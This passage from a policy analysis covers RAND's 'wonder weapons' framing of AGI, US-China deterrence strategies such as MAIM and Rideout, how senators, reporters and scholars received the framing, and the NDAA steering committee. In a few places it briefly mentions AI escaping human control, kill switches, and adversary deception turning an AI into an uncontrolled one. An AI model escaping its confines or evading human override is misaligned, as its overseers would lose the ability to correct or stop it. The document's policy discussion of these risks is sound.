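The United States could share some technology with China, allow more outside scrutiny of its AI or, at the extreme, deliberately leave its data centres open to attack. The last idea comes from MAIM and would work only if China believed it could do enough damage to punish American misbehaviour. Even making the American AI industry vulnerable would be hard, because much of it is spread across private companies.

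Sharing technology with China could make it better able to attack, and China might doubt that American goodwill would last. Mueller recommends benefits that continue only as long as both sides behave well. He is not optimistic about winning China over soon and expects reassurance to work better with other countries.

The approaches can conflict. A country can't make its data centres as hard as possible to destroy while leaving them exposed to reassure a rival. But some protections, such as spare power supplies, don't threaten anyone. Mueller suggests starting with obvious vulnerabilities and having experts play the attacker to find the less obvious ones.

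He also advises the leading country to avoid "overselling the game-changing military and coercive potential of AGI" to an insecure rival. This advice applies to talk of wonder weapons, including Mitre's public testimony. The government can't prepare for such a weapon without discussing it, but it can discuss how likely the weapon is and what obstacles stand in the way, as well as the advantage it would bring.

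### Where American and Chinese interests overlap

In August 2025, Michael Chase and William Marcellino of RAND examined the reasons the United States and China would have to fight, compete or cooperate over each of Mitre and Predd's five problems. They argued that AGI's arrival could raise the risk of war but also give both countries reasons to reduce that risk. They thought at least some cooperation would probably help both countries avoid outcomes that neither wants, but they did not expect cooperation without deliberate and careful diplomacy.

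There is less room for cooperation on wonder weapons than on most of the five problems. Neither government wants terrorists to have a new virus, but each would like to have a decisive weapon that the other lacks. Still, both want to avoid a war that starts because one wrongly thinks the other has such a weapon. They could, for example, promise not to use AI-assisted hacking against each other's nuclear command systems, and set up a direct line for questions about suspicious activity. Neither would have to give up AGI research.

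A ban on the weapon itself would be much harder to enforce, because inspectors can't easily tell a military model from a commercial one. Vaynman and Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues, propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military AI to use recognisable hardware, watermarks or safety procedures. This might work for drones, which inspectors can examine, but it would do less to control cyber weapons, because a government could secretly run the same model on ordinary commercial chips.

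The diplomacy has made a modest start. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) reports that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. CNAS recommends using that channel to discuss AGI. It also advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets AGI first, which shows how strongly the two countries would still be competing during any talks.

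### The Rideout strategy

In nuclear strategy, to "ride out" an attack is to absorb it before retaliating. Frelinger and Mueller draw on developments that stabilised the US-Soviet nuclear rivalry. In 1956, RAND's staff followed the same logic when they asked for shelters and alternate airfields rather than just more bombers.

Frelinger and Mueller want to make the American AI industry more resilient, so that an attack on it would achieve less. To deal with a rival's wonder weapon, they also want the United States to develop counters to an enemy's AI-enabled weapons as these appear. If China found a way to blind American radar, for instance, the United States would need to understand the method and build a replacement for the radar before China could exploit it.

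An anonymous blogger's *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026) adds detail, describing a Strategic AI Response Agency to develop countermeasures and a National Intelligence Center for AI to watch for dangerous uses of the technology. The Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office would help coordinate them.

The same review lists five assumptions behind a sprint to AGI that Frelinger and Mueller consider risky to rely on together. They are that the United States will get there first, gain the benefits quickly and keep a lasting monopoly, that its rivals won't attack, and that the upheaval at home will stay manageable. If each assumption independently had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance of all five being true would be about 33 percent. Rideout is meant to leave the country in a tolerable position in the other 67 percent of cases.

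The reviewer mainly objects that Rideout underrates the runaway lead that supporters of the dominance doctrine expect from self-improving AI. Nuclear weapons can't improve themselves, so the Cold War may be a poor guide. IAPS likewise considers whether such an "intelligence explosion" could give one country unrivalled dominance, and notes that the gap in capabilities matters, not which country crosses some line a week earlier.

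If China is six months ahead and both countries' AI becomes twice as capable every year, China's AI will always be about 1.4 times as capable as America's. But suppose the first doubling takes a year, each later one takes half as long as the one before, and the United States follows the same path six months behind. China's AI is still about 1.4 times as capable after a year, but nearly five times as capable ten and a half months later. An American agency that needs six months to develop a countermeasure would be preparing for a weapon that China had already replaced.

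METR's evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic makes this objection harder to dismiss. It also weakens Mazarr's own alternative to MAIM, "Resilient Equilibrium", which combines resilience with better intelligence, continued investment in AI and a mutual promise not to attack each other's programmes. Mazarr thinks the danger of weapons that could disarm a whole country is "not so great", partly because he expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small steps, but small steps can still come very quickly.

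But a growing lead in AI doesn't automatically become a growing military lead. China would still have to build and test its weapons, and Fearon's reasons for thinking submarines and hidden warheads could survive don't depend on the United States having equally good AI. Rideout would protect the country best where simple defences such as dispersed launchers and spare communications work, and least against cyberattacks, where new software can be ready almost at once.

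The reviewer also sees a contradiction in Rideout. RAND's researchers doubt that states can tell when a rival is close to AGI, yet Frelinger and Mueller would rely on a new intelligence centre to spot dangerous applications. This is less damaging than it seems, because a false alarm under Rideout could lead the Pentagon to waste money on a countermeasure it didn't need, while one under MAIM could lead to an attack on China.

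Cost is a bigger problem. Frelinger and Mueller reportedly call Rideout relatively cheap, but duplicate data centres, protection for researchers and two new organisations would be expensive, and could take money and engineers away from AI research. Jackson (2026) partly answers this in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. He treats resilience as part of competing, since a country that falls behind early may pull ahead later if it copes better with the disruption.

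China might also misread American preparations. Stronger data centres and better defences would make it safer for the United States to start a confrontation, so Chinese leaders could take them as a sign that it intended to start one. Mueller's advice to choose measures that don't threaten others would help, but some of Rideout's countermeasures would have to be weapons.

Even a strategy for surviving someone else's wonder weapon requires the United States to stay near the front of AI development. Its engineers can't counter an AI-designed weapon they don't understand, and they may need comparable AI to understand it in time. Mazarr therefore recommends investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and Frelinger and Mueller want to avoid disrupting American progress. Their advice differs from Mitre and Predd's mainly in what the government should secure first, and following it would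 leave the United States able to seize an advantage if one appeared.

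## How did defence and AI audiences receive the framing?

Mitre and Predd took their February 2025 paper to senators, Pentagon staff and AI researchers, but few published replies seem to argue with it in detail. The fullest is Fearon's chapter in Kreps and colleagues, which Mitre and Predd helped commission. The rest of the public response is mainly a hearing record, a few press reports, notices of talks, and papers that cite the RAND paper in passing or use the term "wonder weapon" without crediting it.

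Criticism like Fearon's is better evidence that RAND changed anyone's mind than a single citation is, because a critic has read the argument and formed a view of it. An author who cites the paper once may only have wanted a footnote for a familiar point. Use of the phrase "wonder weapons" is weaker evidence still, because the phrase is about eighty years older than the paper.

### An hour with two senators

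Two of the nine members of the Senate's cybersecurity subcommittee came to hear Mitre on 25 March 2025. They were the chairman, Mike Rounds of South Dakota, and the senior Democrat, Jacky Rosen of Nevada. The hearing lasted 58 minutes, according to the official record, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025).

Mitre testified alongside Dan Tadross of Scale AI and David Ferris of Cohere, whose companies sell AI to governments. Both wanted the Pentagon to buy and use AI faster. Tadross told the senators that China led the United States on data, had caught up on algorithms and was behind only on computing power. He added that the Chinese military had issued 81 contracts to language-model companies in the first half of 2024.

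Mitre read out all five problems, including the splendid first cyber strike. The senators then asked him seven questions, none about wonder weapons. Rounds acknowledged Mitre's "warning signs" but said the United States couldn't slow down because its competitors would outpace it. He asked how the country could keep going without losing sight of the dangers.

Mitre "wholeheartedly" agreed that America should stay at the forefront. He advised the government to learn what private companies' AI can already do, look for military uses, and plan for contingencies such as an AI escaping control or China unexpectedly getting ahead. He mentioned possible pathways to a "wonder weapon" among the military uses, and no one at the hearing used the phrase again.

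Rounds had treated the race with China as a given. Mitre had warned minutes earlier that such a race could itself cause a conflict, but he didn't repeat the warning in his answer. Wanting the United States to lead is compatible with worrying about the race, but the senators heard nothing about how to reconcile the two.

Mitre raised other items on his list when questions allowed. Rosen, a former computer programmer, asked how to write guardrails and benchmarks without stifling innovation. Mitre replied that companies release models with "no user manual", so the government needs to test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks or help a nonexpert design a biological weapon. He left the question of regulation to the government. When Rounds asked how directly humans should control weapons, Mitre mentioned kill switches and cutting off a model that had escaped its confines. When Rosen asked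 about the workforce, Mitre predicted that militaries that fully embrace AI would probably have a significant advantage over those that don't. This falls under RAND's second problem, systemic shifts.

The remaining questions were about energy, procurement, and whether industry and the Pentagon had a regular place to exchange ideas. Rosen also made the hearing's most sceptical remark about autonomous warfare, asking why a war with no human in the loop shouldn't be fought as a video game to save lives.

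At the public hearing, neither senator accepted or challenged Mitre's claim about wonder weapons, and neither asked how likely they were or what evidence Mitre had. The senators may have discussed such weapons just before the hearing, when they met in private with Cyber Command, DARPA and the Pentagon's AI office. A senator with questions about secret American cyber weapons would have asked them in that meeting.

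### What reporters kept

The Washington Times (2025) opened its report the next day by saying that RAND was warning lawmakers to prepare for the "sudden emergence" of AI wonder weapons in cyberspace. Mitre had said only that AGI "might" produce one. The article doesn't quote his "might" until three paragraphs later, so anyone who reads only the first sentence is told that these weapons are coming.

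That sentence also changed Mitre's single weapon to several and attributed the warning to RAND rather than to Mitre personally. It fairly reported that he wanted lawmakers to prepare, but he had asked them to plan for AGI in general, with the wonder weapon as one of five possibilities.

The rest of the article covers both shifts in the balance of power and AI that escapes human control, with some background on OpenAI's 2023 team for preventing AI from going rogue. It leaves out empowered nonexperts and instability, which Fearon ranks above wonder weapons.

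Specialist reporters led with the Pentagon's slowness. Weber's *Senate panel sees opportunity for accelerating use of artificial intelligence* (2025) emphasised changing procurement rules and adopting AI faster to counter Chinese cyberattacks. *Hearing 3-25-25* (2025), from the newsletter Nimitz Tech, opened with the witnesses' warning that the United States was losing its lead. These accounts are closer to how the senators and witnesses spent the hour. Mitre spent only a few sentences on the wonder weapon, though it makes a more striking opening.

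### Talks and an interview

On 28 May 2025, Mitre, Predd and their RAND colleagues Jeff Alstott and Casey Dugan presented the five problems at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. The event notice repeats the paper's remarks about uncertainty and lists no outside speaker to respond. It doesn't record whether the audience asked hard questions.

Two weeks later, Mitre briefed Strategic Multilayer Assessment and compared AGI to a team of geniuses working together. He had spent more than a decade at the Pentagon and served as executive director of the 2018 National Defense Strategy. The briefing's published summary covers all five problems.

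But the summary mixes up the first two problems. It describes a systemic shift as possible if a country adopts AGI successfully and gains "a decisive strategic advantage as the first adopter". Mitre had separated the two in the Senate, saying that adoption tends to matter more than being first. Someone who read only the summary could conclude that RAND thinks nearly everything depends on being first. The summary doesn't record how the audience reacted.

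Predd discussed the paper on The Trajectory, Daniel Faggella's podcast about what should come after humanity. The episode, *Competitive and Cooperative Dynamics of AGI*, is the fourth in a series on whether the United States and China can cooperate on AGI. According to the episode notes, Predd advised leaders to assume that AGI will be transformational if it arrives, and to recognise that progress is moving faster than governance. The notes link to the paper but don't mention wonder weapons. The series is mostly about RAND's fifth problem, the risk that a race leads to conflict.

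A year after the paper came out, Mitre and Predd (2026, *The Geopolitics of AGI*) were still presenting their work to policymakers, this time in a RAND webinar. These events show that RAND could find people willing to listen, but we can't tell from an event notice whether those people came to take wonder weapons more seriously.

### What happened to the claim in other papers

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published the month after the RAND paper, Hendrycks and colleagues cite Mitre and Predd for the idea that AI might produce a strategic surprise, but don't discuss their paper further. They also make a distinction that Mitre should have made in his testimony.

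They divide "superweapons" into two groups. The first would give a state "subnuclear dominance", the ability to subdue its opponents without disrupting nuclear deterrence. Their examples are next-generation drones, devices that destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's critical infrastructure. The second would give a state a "strategic monopoly" by upsetting the nuclear balance, for instance by locating every submarine or stopping every missile.

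Mitre's splendid first cyber strike is a form of subnuclear dominance, and he could have told the senators so in one sentence. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, think superintelligence could go further than that. They compare a country that alone had it to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

Amadori and colleagues, by contrast, seem to have broadened the claim. Their list of weapons, which draws on both RAND and Aschenbrenner, includes cyberwarfare "potentially capable of completely disabling retaliatory capabilities". Mitre's version "completely disables a retaliatory cyber strike". Their wording doesn't limit the retaliation to cyber strikes, so it seems to cover every kind, including nuclear missiles.

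It is hard to say whether they misread RAND or merged its example with Aschenbrenner's, because the list doesn't give a separate source for each item. They credit Aschenbrenner alone with the idea that missile defences could undermine mutual assured destruction, and they keep the word "potentially". But they omit the three assumptions that Mitre and Predd attached to their scenario, and a reader could easily take the list as RAND's support for the dominance doctrine.

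Other papers cite RAND's work more briefly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on building safeguards into AI chips, includes Mitre and Predd in its references. Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI list RAND's September 2025 volume among the widely cited works on AI and security, alongside *Situational Awareness* and *Superintelligence Strategy*. They start by observing that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic shifts have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons have, which makes systemic shifts look more important than wonder weapons.

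Yet they also describe how AI could suddenly produce a military advantage. The advantage depends on how many decisions ahead a planner can reliably see. Suppose Chinese planners can see eight decisions ahead, and a supply route that looks attractive to them leads to disaster after ten. An American AI would have to see ten decisions ahead to design that trap, so a small improvement from nine to ten would give the US a new option, and China would have no warning of it.

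This supports one of Mitre and Predd's less developed examples, an AGI that plans far better than human staffs. It doesn't answer Fearon's objection that planners lack information.

By October 2026, scholars were also discussing Fearon's reply. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) discusses his view that countermeasures could defeat a first strike, along with the view that spies would soon erase any advantage. It then warns that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, could make states quick to fire in a crisis. It compares this with the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war, and considers such risk-taking especially likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very rapidly.

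Discussion on the AI forums has also tended towards the stronger claim. The forum essays on AI and second-strike forces debate whether a superpower could disarm Russia or China, though Mitre never told the Senate that one could. Clark's newsletter, by contrast, discussed RAND's work on preventive attack, which concerns what leaders might believe about AGI.

### The same phrase without the paper

Iskander Rehman's essay for the Modern War Institute contains a passage very close to RAND's. He considers it "certainly possible" that superintelligence will bring a first-mover advantage through a wonder weapon. The weapon he describes could get past cyberdefences, disable an enemy's command systems and outperform any enemy system. This is much broader than the cyberattack Mitre describes, and it includes disabling command systems, which Mitre left out.

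Rehman doesn't name the RAND paper in the text, but he did the research while he was a senior political scientist at RAND, and he thanks Mitre, Predd and Geist for comments on a draft. These ties explain the resemblance, so the essay shows how the idea developed among RAND's own researchers and isn't independent support from West Point.

Rehman raises the possibility but argues mostly against it. He thinks AI will probably distort nuclear deterrence without ending it, because hiding will improve along with detection. For instance, a navy might send out underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine's behaviour. He also cites Ding's work on the slow spread of technology.

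He advises American officials to "temper sweeping assertions" about building AI *Wunderwaffen*. Talk of such weapons could worsen a nuclear competition with both Russia and China that the United States may no longer be able to afford to dominate. Mueller similarly advises against overselling AGI. Officials who followed this advice could still look for a wonder weapon, as Mitre recommends, but would have to discuss it more carefully in public.

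Rehman also connects two of RAND's problems that Mitre and Predd list separately. If an AI's safeguards depend on what it perceives, an enemy that hides its missiles by flooding the AI with false data might also damage those safeguards. A fog-of-war machine could then accidentally turn the opponent's AI into an uncontrolled one. Rehman suggests that nuclear powers might eventually agree to leave certain AI systems alone for this reason. The argument is speculative, but it gives even a country that is winning at deception some reason for restraint.

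Oscar Delaney's paper for IAPS puts "wonder weapons" in quotation marks without saying where the phrase comes from. Delaney tests MAIM and draws on RAND researchers' criticism of it, so he engages seriously with RAND's work on deterrence, but he gives wonder weapons only one sentence. In his account, a country first gains a large lead in AI and then uses it to build such weapons, whereas for Mitre and Predd the advantage comes from the weapon's sudden appearance.

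A lead that grows over months or years gives China time to notice and respond, as Delaney expects. If a weapon appears without warning, China has no time to respond, and threats of sabotage can't stop the project because nobody has detected it.

Delaney breaks the case for MAIM into three claims and puts a rough probability on each:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70 percent).
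- If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
- If it does, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM will describe what happens. Delaney doubts the first claim mainly because even superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. Tiny drones might block some missile launchers with small explosions, but dozens of warheads could remain. If this reassured China's leaders enough to lower the first probability to 30 percent, the overall chance would fall to about 11 percent. Fearon's argument would then weaken the case for MAIM as well as for the wonder weapon, since leaders who trusted their missiles would have less reason to sabotage American AI.

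Delaney also separates two meanings of "decisive". A country has a decisive advantage if it is almost certain to achieve its aims against any opponent. It has an *overwhelming* advantage only if it can do so while suffering almost no harm itself. A United States that could defeat China but might lose some cities would have a decisive advantage but not an overwhelming one, and might well decide that the victory wasn't worth it.

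### Did the framing reach the law?

Four months after the hearing, Rounds introduced a bill that would have required the Pentagon to create an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. The bill, *S. 2604* (U.S. Senate, 2025), defines AGI much as RAND does, as AI that could match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. The committee was to forecast progress towards AGI, assess what rivals were doing and plan how to use AGI and defend against it.

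The timing suggests that Mitre may have had some influence. When Rounds asked at the hearing how the Pentagon could make better use of the private sector, Mitre answered that the Pentagon mainly lacked a way to anticipate where AI would be in a few years. Rounds's committee would have done that. But the bill does not mention RAND, wonder weapons or first-mover advantage, and Rounds had other advisers, including those he met in private that day. Similar definitions of AGI are common outside RAND.

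Congress put a revised version of the bill into the annual defence act, which became law on 18 December 2025. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) focuses less on AGI than the bill did. The committee's name no longer includes AGI, and its remit covers any AI more advanced than existing systems. Congress also dropped the bill's definition of AGI, which leaves the term undefined in the act, as Lawfare points out. In DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025), the reporter Jon Harper used IBM's definition to explain the term.

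Congress removed the bill's suggestion that the Pentagon might help pay for AGI through purchase commitments or loan guarantees. It added more about control, including how humans could override AI and how AI might affect commanders. The Pentagon's second-ranking civilian and the country's second-ranking military officer lead the committee, which must meet at least once every three months.

Other groups can claim some of the credit. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation lists the committee among its successes in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*. The act also orders a task force on AI "sandboxes", isolated computing environments for experiments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Mitre had asked for operators to be able to experiment with AI, but at the same hearing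 Tadross had also called for experiments in low-risk environments.

The act is therefore good evidence that Congress wants the Pentagon to plan for AGI, but weak evidence that RAND persuaded it to, and no evidence that Congress accepted the wonder-weapon argument. The committee's report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. If that part discusses first-mover advantage or cites Mitre and Predd, the case for RAND's influence will be much stronger.

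### Which problems did each audience take up?

The table compares what people wrote about the problems on RAND's list, whether or not they drew on it. A dash means the problem doesn't appear.

| | Wonder weapons | Systemic shifts | Empowered nonexperts | Artificial entities | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Senators' questions** | – | Procurement, workforce | – | Human control of weapons | – |
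| **The Washington Times** | Opening sentence | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| **Hendrycks and colleagues** | Superweapons | Economic power | Terrorism | Loss of control | Main subject |
| **Modern War Institute** | Raised, then doubted | Slow spread of AI | Briefly | Runaway AI | Main subject |
| **IAPS** | One sentence | Industrial and military lead | – | Briefly | Main subject |
| **Section 1535** | Rivals' AGI, in general terms | Adoption by the Pentagon | – | Human override | – |

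The senators and the drafters of Section 1535 were most interested in adoption. They oversee and fund a large organisation, and they can change adoption with money and rules. The writers on deterrence cared more about instability, the fifth problem, which the senators never asked about. Rounds's view that America can't slow down may help explain why, since instability is an awkward problem for anyone who has already decided to race.

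The defence side paid the least attention to empowered nonexperts, although this is the problem on which RAND has the most direct evidence. Mitre raised it when Rosen asked about benchmarks, but nobody followed up. A subcommittee on military cyber operations may have seen terrorists with biological weapons as another committee's responsibility.

Pruet and colleagues found the same interest in adoption when they interviewed senior national security figures for OpenAI. Many interviewees called adoption the decisive factor. One said officials had enough information about AI but suffered from a "visceral belief gap". The retired general Jack Shanahan described decision-makers torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers. Danzig, the former navy secretary, compared a military that can't absorb AI to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.
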